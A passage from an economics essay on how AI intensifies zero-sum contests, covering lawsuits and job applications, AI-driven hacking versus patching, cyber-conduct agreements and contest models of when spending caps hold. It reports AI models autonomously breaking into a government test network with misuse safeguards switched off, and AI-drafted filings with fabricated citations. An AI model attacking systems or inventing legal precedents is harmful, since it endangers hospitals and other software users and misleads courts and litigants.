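They are right about the pressure, since even New Jersey's towns and unions, which dealt with each other for years, ended up hiring lawyers almost every time. But "inevitable" is too strong, because some rivals can agree on a limit without a regulator, as they do in expedited arbitration. Courts, employers and agencies can also change which documents they accept without waiting for the rivals to agree. They have more reason to act than stock exchanges do, because the race takes up their time, while exchanges earn money from it.

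*AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, a commentary in Gulf Times, argues more broadly that a large and probably growing share of economic activity is a zero-sum struggle that adds nothing to growth or welfare. For example, if opposing law firms can both use AI to analyse every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage. The New Jersey results support this for two sides that can both afford lawyers. But the commentary does not measure the share or its growth, and it does not consider that better research might help a judge reach the right decision.

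The commentary also argues that many of AI's benefits will be almost free and so will barely appear in GDP. A chatbot that helps a tenant write a complaint is one example. Even if AI in law never raises measured growth, it could be worth a lot to people who can't afford a lawyer.

### What people without lawyers gain

Both predictions apply best to rivals who start out evenly matched, and many don't. In New Jersey, employers facing a union with a lawyer won 19% of cases when they had no lawyer and 45% when they had one. An AI system that did a lawyer's work for the weaker side would make the result depend less on money. The public would gain from this even if the positional share is 1, because it has an interest in the right side winning.

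Some litigants say AI already helps them. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* (2026) quotes a man with no legal training, who speaks English as a second language, calling AI "a game changer" for drafting the suits he and his son filed. Schneier and Sanders note that AI also helps ordinary people write the specific comments that agencies find harder to dismiss.

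A document that looks professional doesn't replace a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints from people without lawyers. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. These plaintiffs may have had weaker cases, or cases they would otherwise never have filed. They were more often first-time plaintiffs, so habitual litigants don't explain the pattern.

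A study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* found that self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time even before AI. AI can make their position worse by inventing precedents. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and people without subscriptions to legal databases are the least able to check them. Free access to court decisions would help these people without limiting anyone.

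Settlements are the best sign that some people gain. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements a quarter before AI and more than 900 by mid-2025. Dismissals, which usually leave the plaintiff with nothing, rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, roughly five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Georgetown Law emphasises that these litigants now lose less often and settle more, but the share of cases that judges dismissed also rose, from 60% to 63%.

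Some of the new settlements presumably compensate people for real wrongs, while others are cheaper for the defendant than fighting. The counts don't show how many there are of each kind. A limit that kept out all the new cases would prevent both kinds of settlement.

It is also uncertain how much job applicants gain from better writing. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com rewarded applications tailored to the job but gave no detectable weight to more general qualities such as clear English. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that other researchers found evidence against their signalling account in a similar market, so polished English may matter more elsewhere.

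### Four limits and who pays for them

| Limit | What it reduces | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Page limits** | Reading, and some matched effort | People with complicated cases |
| **Higher filing fees** | Number of lawsuits | People with small claims or little money |
| **Caps on applications** | Number of applications | Applicants who need many attempts |
| **Tests or interviews** | Reliance on documents | Employers, and applicants who perform badly under pressure |

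Page limits are the easiest to defend in court because both sides get the same limit, the court can check it by counting, and neither side has to worry that the other will submit more. But lawyers may spend just as long polishing fewer pages, and a page limit doesn't limit the number of cases. A Canadian appeal judge has already warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

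Filing fees reduce the number of cases, but they can deter strong claims while letting weak ones through. If the federal fee rose from $405 to $1,000, a worker with a 90% chance of recovering $1,000 in unpaid wages could expect only $900 from suing and would not sue. Someone with a 5% chance of winning $50,000 could expect $2,500 and still would. Refunding the fee to anyone whose complaint survives the first request to dismiss it would shift more of the cost to people with weak claims, although everyone would still need the money upfront.

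A cap on applications could help both applicants and employers. Suppose 60 workers each apply for all 20 jobs on a site, so every employer gets 60 applications. If the site limits each worker to 5, employers get an average of 15 and can read them all. There are still 20 jobs for 60 workers, so the average applicant's chance is unchanged. An application also becomes a sign of interest again, because the worker chose that job over others. The cap would hurt people whom most employers turn down, such as those with unusual careers, because they may need dozens of applications to find an employer who will hire them.

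Tests and interviews are the most direct way to replace the lost signal, but they take a lot of time. Interviewing all 63 applicants for 15 minutes each would take almost 16 hours, for a Freelancer.com job that pays about $108. Employers would first need to shortlist applicants, perhaps at random from those who meet the basic requirements, and then give them a short paid task. If the job allows AI, the task should too, since the employer wants to know how well the person works with it. Interviews would also remove some of the help AI gives people who speak English as a second language.

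Courts can't easily replace documents with interviews, because hearings take up judges' time and only Congress can add federal judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, or sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court. These changes would preserve access better than a higher fee, but people with small claims would bear the risk that a machine or a hurried official misreads their case. A right to have a judge review the decision would reduce that risk but would use up some of the time saved.

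## Finding and exploiting software flaws

When opposing lawyers both get better at drafting, the judge has more to read and the likely outcome barely changes. Attackers and defenders of computer systems also compete, but they can use the same skill for opposite purposes. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can use it to break in or report it to the programmers, who then release a fix, called a patch. The value of the skill depends on who finds the flaw and what they do next.

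Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same free program to display scans, and it has a flaw that its programmers don't know about. Security researchers call this a zero-day, because the programmers have had zero days to fix it. If a criminal gang finds the flaw first, it can lock the hospitals' files and collect $5 million in ransom, while the attack costs the hospitals $50 million, including cancelled operations and repairs. If the programmers find it first, one patch can protect all 1,000 hospitals, and the gang earns nothing from the flaw.

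The gang profits only because the hospitals are behind, so its gain is relative. But the hospitals lose ten times what the gang gains, so the attack mostly destroys wealth. Real attacks can be just as wasteful. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

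Finding flaws in one's own software is an absolute capability. Its positional share may even be negative, since a bank gains when a competitor reports a flaw in code they both use. Stealing a rival's secrets is closer to positional, and if both sides get better at sabotage, both end up worse off. But repair, theft and sabotage can all begin with finding a flaw, so limiting that skill would also restrict people trying to fix flaws.

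### What AI can now do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every run they completed. No model had finished AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

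The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI didn't plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

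A real attack would be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's safeguards against misuse were off. But at $168 per attempt, an attacker can afford to fail often. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that rating as the ability to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

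Defenders also have new tools. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of free code that other programs reuse. Each proof establishes that no input within stated limits can crash the program, whereas an ordinary test checks only the inputs it runs. A separate program checks every step of the proof. While writing the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

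The proofs cover only 239 entry points, where tests feed data into the libraries, and only inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled version of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They can't stop an intruder who has a stolen password. But within those limits, a proof keeps its value no matter how skilled attackers become.

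### Why attack can gain first and defence later

AI helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters which side gains when both improve equally at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that equal growth can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so an invader can mass its troops at a weak point. If both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to hold every point.

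For software, suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the owner finds D and fixes them all. If the two searches are independent, the owner will have fixed a fraction D/N of the attacker's finds, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. In the table, N is 100 and both sides find the same number. The attacker's positional share is what it loses when the owner finds one more flaw (A/N), divided by what it gains by finding one more itself (1 − D/N).

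| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Attacker's positional share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of the flaws. After that, the attacker loses more from the owner's extra finds than it gains from its own. The positional share therefore rises from 0.11 to 9 within a single contest, so an estimate made this year could be badly wrong next year.

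The lower rows make the owner look safer than it is, because an intruder may need only one flaw. In this example, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws doesn't fall below one until each side finds 99 of the 100. Some intruders don't need an undiscovered flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in summer 2026, models from four leading AI companies got into real systems, mostly by simple methods such as using exposed login details.

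Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that no new flaws appear during the search. In practice, programmers add flaws when they write new code, so owners have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Their assumption that the two sides search independently may be too favourable to the attacker. Two sides using similar AI tools may find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that this overlap helps the defender.

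The most important assumption in 2026 is that the owner fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only half, the attacker's total of usable flaws never falls, and reaches 50 when both sides have found all 100. Equal growth starts to favour defence only if owners fix more than half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them.

### Are owners fixing flaws fast enough?

The most detailed public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a model that is good at finding flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the count at 37,966 findings in November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

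As of September, Anthropic had reported only about 8% of its findings to the people who maintain the software, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Most of the backlog of 37,000 was therefore flaws that programmers hadn't been told about, rather than warnings they had ignored. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the public count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch.

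Reports also take time to check, and a small team can spend much of its week on invalid ones without making anyone safer. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

Large projects are patching much faster. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

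A patch protects only those who install it. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. AI may leave users even less time to install patches before an attack. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Programmers often keep a flaw secret until its patch is ready, but this secrecy is less useful if an agent needs only a few clues to build an attack.

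Defenders also can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, as the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September. An attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could cause the kind of failure it is trying to prevent.

In early November officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record patching. Later that month the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Some of these attacks might have happened without AI, and the report doesn't measure the damage. Still, the evidence suggests that organisations with old, unrepaired weaknesses are falling behind attackers, while the largest software makers may be closer to the stage where equal growth helps them.

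### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

An inspector who found a flaw-hunting tool would struggle to tell whether its owner meant to repair software or attack it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have found that cyber weapons are hard to limit through arms control. Governments have had more success negotiating over how states use the ability to find flaws.

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to cooperate on cybercrime investigations and to hold high-level talks twice a year. Both countries kept all their hacking tools and remained free to spy for national security.

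The terms required little of the United States, which said it didn't steal secrets for its companies anyway. China had more to give up, but it had reason to agree. US prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in 2014 with hacking companies, and the US government was considering sanctions.

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins it attributed to groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms, public exposure of its hackers and US government action. Some groups may simply have become harder to detect.

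The restraint didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. A month later US prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose.

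This record offers some support for limits on conduct. Victims and security companies could detect many of the break-ins, so nobody had to inspect a government's computers. The wording about purpose was the weak point. A stolen engine design can help an air force, a company or both, and investigators who trace the theft still have to show whom it was meant to benefit.

### United Nations norms

Also in 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. Under two of these, states should not breach international law by intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. In December the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the experts' report. That same month, hackers cut off power to about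 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

The norm against damaging infrastructure avoids one problem of the US–China understanding, because a blackout is easier to recognise than a motive. But someone still has to establish who caused the blackout, and US prosecutors didn't charge Russian military intelligence officers until almost five years after the Ukrainian attack. The norms set no penalty, and criminal gangs never agreed to them. Other governments can use them as a shared standard for condemning an attack or imposing sanctions, but that didn't prevent the Ukrainian attack or NotPetya.

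The norm on reporting flaws depends less on trust, because a government that reports a flaw protects its own citizens who use the software, whether or not its rivals report flaws too. But it also gives up a chance to spy through that flaw, which is why governments keep some flaws secret.

### Giving defenders new models first

An AI company can restrict a new capability by choosing who uses it first, which requires no promise from attackers. In April 2026 about 50 Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos Preview, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October Anthropic introduced a free scanner that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

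Under the earlier formula, giving the owner a new model first can prevent a dangerous peak in the number of flaws the attacker can use, but it doesn't change the final number. Suppose each side can find 20 of the 100 flaws, which leaves the attacker with 16 it can use, and the new model raises the number each can find to 60. If both get the model at once and the attacker finishes searching before the owner patches anything new, the attacker has 48 usable flaws, falling to 24 once the owner catches up. If the owner gets the model first and finishes patching, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 16 to 8, then rise to 24 when it gets the model too.

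The benefit of a head start depends on whether owners can finish patching in time. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber capability. The gap later narrowed, although AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. Anthropic's public count had reached only 217 fixes after seven months. At that pace, the head start could end before many open-source projects have finished patching. The NCSC also found that attackers were getting access to AI through illegal resellers, which can shorten the head start.

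Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. If a company leaves out hospitals in a rival country, those hospitals get no head start and face the same attackers later. If it includes an intelligence agency, the agency might keep the flaws it finds for spying. The company could require partners to report flaws in shared software within a fixed time, and withdraw access from those that don't. It could also pay for more people to check reports and write patches, which would probably do more for open-source projects than adding partners to find more flaws.

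## How to estimate what mutual restraint would save

Every limit has a downside. For example, reserving a new AI model for selected defenders denies it to everyone else. To judge whether a limit is worthwhile, we need to estimate how much less the rivals would spend and what other people would lose.

### Two rivals and one prize

Suppose two software companies are bidding for a government contract that would earn the winner $100 million, before the cost of bidding. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on bids. If one spends $30 million and the other $10 million, their chances are 75% and 25%. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Corchón's *The theory of contests* derives how much each rival spends.

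If a company spends x and its rival spends y, both in millions of dollars, its expected gain is

100 × x/(x + y) − x

If a company spends $x million and its rival spends $y million, an extra $1 million raises the company's expected winnings by about $100y/(x + y)² million. The company spends more until that gain falls to $1 million. The two companies are identical, so x equals y and the condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1, which gives x = 25. Each company spends $25 million, and their combined spending equals half the $100 million prize.

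If both companies were spending only $10 million, another $1 million would raise one company's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, which is worth $2.4 million. At $25 million each, another $1 million would raise it only to 51%, which is worth slightly less than it costs.

If a rule caps each bid at $5 million, both companies spend the maximum and still have an even chance of winning, but together they save $40 million. Each can expect to gain $45 million instead of $25 million. Either could gain more by secretly breaking the rule, so this estimate assumes that someone enforces it.

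### More than two rivals

If n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V, each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n. The table keeps the prize at $100 million.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Saved by a cap of $5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $22.2 million | $66.7 million | $51.7 million |
| 5 | $16 million | $80 million | $55 million |
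| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $40 million |
| 20 | $4.75 million | $95 million | Nothing |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but their total spending approaches the value of the prize. With 20 rivals, the $5 million cap saves nothing because each would spend less than that anyway.

A cap can also attract new rivals. Corchón describes a version of the model in which people choose between joining the contest and doing productive work. Suppose any company could earn $4 million from productive work. Without a cap, five companies bid, because each can expect to gain exactly $4 million. With the cap, each of the five could expect $15 million, so others would join until there were 11. Total spending would fall by $25 million to $55 million, but the six newcomers would give up $24 million of productive work, so the cap would save only $1 million. Limits therefore save more in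 contests that newcomers can't easily enter.

### Checking the formula against real contests

Real spending often differs from what the formula predicts. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, note that lobbyists often spend very little compared with what they stand to win, while people in laboratory contests tend to spend too much, sometimes more than the prize is worth. They show that both can happen if each extra dollar of winnings matters less to a contestant than the one before. Contestants then spend a lot relative to small prizes, like those in a laboratory, but only a small fraction of the value of a large prize. Other possible explanations include lobbyists' dislike of risk and laboratory contestants' enjoyment of winning.

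When rivals' actual spending is known, it is safer to start from that. Suppose two industries each spend $5 million lobbying over a subsidy worth $1 billion. The formula predicts that they will spend $500 million in total, but a limit can't save more than the $10 million they actually spend.

For high-speed trading, researchers have estimated the prize at $5 billion a year, but not how much firms spend competing for it. If six equal firms competed, the formula would put their combined spending at five-sixths of the prize, or about $4.2 billion a year. This is only a rough guess, because the formula assumes that a firm slightly behind its rivals wins almost as often as they do, whereas a firm with a tiny lead in speed can win nearly every race.

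Rivals spend less when money has less effect on their chances of winning. Suppose the chance of winning the contract depends on the square root of spending, so that a company has to spend four times as much as its rival to be twice as likely to win. Each company then spends $12.5 million instead of $25 million, and the $5 million cap saves $15 million instead of $40 million.

The formula for identical rivals also leaves out any loss from picking a worse winner. Suppose the contract is worth $300 million to one company, which can do the job cheaply, and $100 million to the other. By Corchón's formula for unequal rivals, the stronger company spends about $56 million, the weaker one spends about $19 million, and the stronger one wins 75% of the time. Capping each company's spending at $5 million saves $65 million but gives them equal chances of winning. Because the contract then goes more often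 to the company that gains less from it, their combined expected winnings fall by $50 million, leaving a net saving of $15 million. The stronger company ends up about $24 million worse off, so it has good reason to oppose the cap.

### What the spending does for other people

Even a contest between equals can produce something useful. In the original example, the bids might include designs and test results that the government can use whoever wins. If each dollar spent on bids gives outsiders 60 cents of benefit, the cap costs them $24 million, and the net saving falls from $40 million to $16 million.

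| Benefit to outsiders per dollar spent | Effect of the cap on outsiders | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | Gain $20 million | $60 million |
| $0 | None | $40 million |
| $0.60 | Lose $24 million | $16 million |
| $1.00 | Lose $40 million | $0 |
| $1.50 | Lose $60 million | −$20 million |

Above $1, the cap does more harm than good, even though both companies want it. Company research is probably above $1, since it returns at least twice as much to society as to the company. The first row describes spending that harms outsiders, such as long court filings that a judge has to read.

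The cap eliminates only the benefit of the spending it removes, which may be lower per dollar than the average. If the first $5 million of each bid pays for a working prototype and the rest pays for a better presentation, the cap preserves nearly all the benefit. A complete ban on spending would also prevent the prototypes from being built.

Congleton (1989), in *Efficient Status Seeking*, made a similar argument about contests for status. People tend to spend too much on them, as they do in rent-seeking, but many of these contests significantly benefit people who aren't taking part. Henderson's *some status games are worth playing* contrasts mountaineers competing to reach the highest peaks, who do little for anyone else, with scientists competing for prestige, who produce knowledge that others can use.

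Congleton also expected societies to drift towards more useful contests. Outsiders have a reason to suppress harmful ones, such as duelling and street racing, and people seeking status often prefer contests that offer something besides rank. According to Henderson, Congleton therefore saw subsidies for science, journalism and public service as a way to encourage productive contests. The drift is weaker when nearly everyone competes, because few outsiders are left to object and anyone who withdraws may lose income as well as status.

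Changing what wins a contest can be better than limiting it. Suppose the government starts to judge bids mainly on their prototypes, and the benefit to outsiders rises from 60 cents to $1.20 for each dollar the companies spend. The companies still spend $50 million, but outsiders now gain $60 million instead of $30 million. This is a $30 million improvement, compared with $16 million from the cap.

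Markets may reduce some of the waste even if no limit is in place. *Polycentric status contests* (Tarko, 2026) models how the supply of positional goods responds to their price. It predicts that markets tend to break up the worst contests into competing status hierarchies and turn the most damaging ones into more beneficial competitions for prestige. Governments, by contrast, often try to support a single dominant hierarchy.

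Under the Tullock formula, splitting a contest into smaller ones can reduce total spending. Ten rivals competing for one $100 million prize spend $90 million in total. If they split into five pairs, each competing for a separate $20 million prize, each pair spends $10 million and the total falls to $50 million. A law that reserved the best jobs for graduates of one university would do the reverse by pushing everyone into the same contest.

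Tarko's optimism fits status, where a community can admire several kinds of achievement, better than it fits many of the prizes that AI helps people win, such as an office only one person can hold. It also doesn't fit high-speed trading, where competition didn't shrink the prize. Tarko's argument is still a good reason to check whether an existing rule is sustaining a contest before adding another to limit it.

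### When better technology increases the waste

In the examples so far, each rival decides how much to spend on a single contest. Firms also decide how many of their people should create wealth and how many should take it from rivals, for instance by suing or lobbying. Glode and Ordoñez (2024), in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking*, model this choice for two firms. Each firm's payoff is

own output × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's output × share taken from the rival

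In a simple example with invented numbers, two rival firms each have 36 employees. Each employee either makes products, which creates $1 million of output a year, or works on taking the rival's output. The share a firm takes is 10% times the square root of the number of employees working on it, so one employee captures 10% and four capture 20%. In equilibrium, each firm has 32 employees making products and 4 taking from the rival.

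At that point, an extra employee is worth the same to the firm in either job. One more employee making products adds $1 million, of which the firm keeps 80%, or $800,000. One more employee taking from the rival captures about another 2.5% of the rival's $32 million output, which is also $800,000.

Now suppose AI doubles the output of everyone who makes products. One more employee making products adds $2 million, of which the firm keeps $1.6 million. One more employee taking from the rival captures about 2.5% of $64 million, also $1.6 million. The two jobs are still equally valuable, so neither firm moves anyone.

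Glode and Ordoñez's first-order condition shows that this is a general result. For two identical firms, it is

c × m′ × (1 − t × a) = c × m × t × a′

Here c is how good the technology is for creating wealth and t is how good it is for taking it. A firm's output is m and the share it takes from its rival is a, both before technology multiplies them. One more employee would add m′ to the first or a′ to the second. c appears on both sides, so it cancels out. A higher t reduces the left side, because a firm keeps less of what it creates, and increases the right side, because taking brings in more. Any improvement in taking therefore shifts employees from creating wealth to taking it, however much creation improves at the same time.

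| Change in technology | Employees creating | Employees taking | Output per firm | Extra output per firm if neither took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32 | 4 | $32 million | $4 million |
| **Creating improves by 100%** | 32 | 4 | $64 million | $8 million |
| **Taking improves by a third** | 27 | 9 | $27 million | $9 million |
| **Both** | 27 | 9 | $54 million | $18 million |

General-purpose AI probably resembles the last row, because the same model can write product code and draft a lawsuit. Output still rises from $32 million to $54 million, so the firms are better off with AI. But each would gain $18 million from an agreement to stop taking, up from $4 million. In one of Glode and Ordoñez's simulations, equal improvements in creating and taking first raised output and eventually lowered it.

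They conclude that better technology increases the need for rules that discourage taking, such as taxes, penalties and stronger property rights. Subsidies for productive uses of technology may not be enough, because they also give rivals more to take.

### Where the model fails

The result assumes that the reward for taking from a rival grows in step with the rival's output. Suppose AI doubles output, so that one more employee making products brings in $1.6 million instead of $800,000. If the law limits damages, one more employee working on lawsuits still brings in $800,000, so the firm moves people from lawsuits to production. Glode and Ordoñez acknowledge this limit, and their lawsuit example assumes that damages can be large. Many prizes, such as a contract with a fixed budget, don't grow when rivals become more productive.

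The technology also has to reach both firms. If only one firm gets better at creating wealth, it moves employees towards creating, because its rival has no more wealth for it to take than before.

The model counts taking as a loss to everyone except the taker, which isn't always right. Glode and Ordoñez include copying a rival's innovations as an example of taking, but customers may get a cheaper product when a second company copies the first. An agreement between the companies not to copy each other could therefore be a cartel.

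AI may also make taking harder. If it helps companies repair their software faster than it helps thieves break in, t falls and some employees move back to creating wealth. But Amegashie (2024), in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*, found in a related model that more secure property increased production and could also increase rent-seeking, because output could grow enough to leave more to take even though a smaller share was exposed.

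Glode and Ordoñez suggest their model may help explain the growth of lawsuits and lobbying. Other causes, such as new laws and larger governments, could also explain that growth, so it is weak evidence that technology is responsible.

### Spending that moves elsewhere

Rivals may respond to a cap by competing in another way, as cigarette companies did after the broadcast advertising ban. Suppose the rule in the contract example caps bids at $5 million but lets the companies lobby officials, and a dollar spent on lobbying improves a company's chances as much as 50 cents spent on its bid. Solving the contest again shows that each company would spend $15 million on lobbying and $5 million on its bid, so together they would save $10 million instead of $40 million. If lobbying worked as well as bidding, they would save nothing. They would forgo lobbying only if it were at most a fifth as effective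 as bidding.

Displacement does even more harm when the capped activity is the useful one. If the bids gave outsiders 60 cents of benefit per dollar and lobbying gives them nothing, outsiders still lose $24 million. The companies save only $10 million, so the cap leaves companies and outsiders together $14 million worse off. Any estimate should therefore include the rivals' next-best way of competing. Lawyers facing a page limit, for example, might spend more on expert witnesses.

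### Savings that are only transfers

The $100 million prize is a transfer, like a fast trader's profit, so it isn't part of the waste. Adding it to the $50 million spent competing for it would put the waste at $150 million, three times the actual amount.

Some of the spending on bids is a transfer too. Suppose the $40 million that the companies no longer spend on bids would all have gone to an AI company, which would have spent $25 million providing the service and kept $15 million as profit. The cap saves the bidders $40 million but costs the AI company its $15 million profit, so it frees only $25 million worth of engineers' time, computing and electricity. If outsiders also lose $24 million of benefits from the bids, the overall gain is $1 million, and even that depends on those resources having equally valuable uses elsewhere.

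## How to judge whether an agreement would hold

An estimate of what a limit would save assumes that every rival keeps to it. A hockey league can enforce a helmet rule and a stock exchange can run auctions, but rival governments, and rival companies in different countries, usually have no authority above them to punish cheating. Without one, their agreement lasts only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

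### When cheating pays

Suppose the government in the earlier example offers its $100 million software contract to the same two companies every year. As before, each can expect to gain $25 million without a spending limit and $45 million if both keep to a cap of $5 million. But a company that knows its rival will spend only $5 million does best by secretly spending about $17 million, which raises its chance of winning to 78% and its expected gain to about $60 million.

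Suppose the rival finds out after the award, and both companies go back to unlimited bidding for good. Cheating then gains about $15 million once and costs $20 million in every later year. If d is what a dollar next year is worth today, keeping to the cap pays as long as

d ≥ (gain from cheating − gain under the cap) / (gain from cheating − gain without a cap)

which is (60.3 − 45)/(60.3 − 25), or about 0.43. Ordinary interest rates leave d far above that. The bigger threat is that the contest may end, because d also has to reflect the chance of another contract. If the companies see only a 40% chance of one each year, the cap fails. A contest that will never be repeated gives neither company a reason to keep its promise.

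| Cap per company | Saved by both together | Each gains by keeping the cap | A cheat gains | Lowest d at which the cap holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $20 million | $35 million | $37.5 million | 0.20 |
| $10 million | $30 million | $40 million | $46.8 million | 0.31 |
| $5 million | $40 million | $45 million | $60.3 million | 0.43 |
| $1 million | $48 million | $49 million | $81 million | 0.57 |

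A lower cap saves the companies more money, but it also makes it cheaper for one of them to win the prize by breaking the agreement. If one company spends $1 million, the other can win 90% of the time by spending $9 million. When d is 0.5, the $5 million cap holds and the $1 million cap doesn't, so the companies save more by agreeing to the $5 million cap.

Cheating can also be most tempting in the contests where a cap would save the most. In the earlier case where doubling the odds took four times the spending, the $5 million cap saves only $15 million but holds if d is at least 0.33. Now suppose whoever spends more always wins, much as the faster firm usually does in high-speed trading. Without a cap, the two companies would on average spend the entire prize between them, so the cap saves $90 million. But a cheat who spends one dollar more than the cap is sure to win, so the cap holds only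 if d is at least 0.53.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, found that states can restrain their arms competition only as far as the danger of war allows. For example, suppose an attacker wins if it has three times as many missiles as its victim, and either side can build 10 before the other notices. If each side keeps 4, a state that cheats would have 14 against 4 and win. If each keeps 6, it would have 16 against 6, which isn't enough.

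Slow detection makes any cap harder to keep, because the cheat collects its extra profit for longer. If the rival needs n years to find out, the condition applies to dⁿ instead of d. With d at 0.7, the $5 million cap holds with a two-year delay (0.7² is 0.49) but not a three-year one (0.34). The $1 million cap fails with a two-year delay. The threat of unlimited bidding may also do little to deter cheating, because it would cost the honest company $20 million a year too, and the cheat may expect to be forgiven instead.

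### Adding a shared danger

The bidding companies lose only money by racing, but companies that develop AI could also cause a disaster that ruins them all, which gives each one a selfish reason to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when that reason is strong enough.

In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits for good. Until then, each firm earns

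e^(αA(own) − βA(rival))

per unit of time, where A is capability. The exponent is the same payoff formula as before, so α and β now set how fast profit grows or shrinks, and the positional share of two level firms is still β/α.

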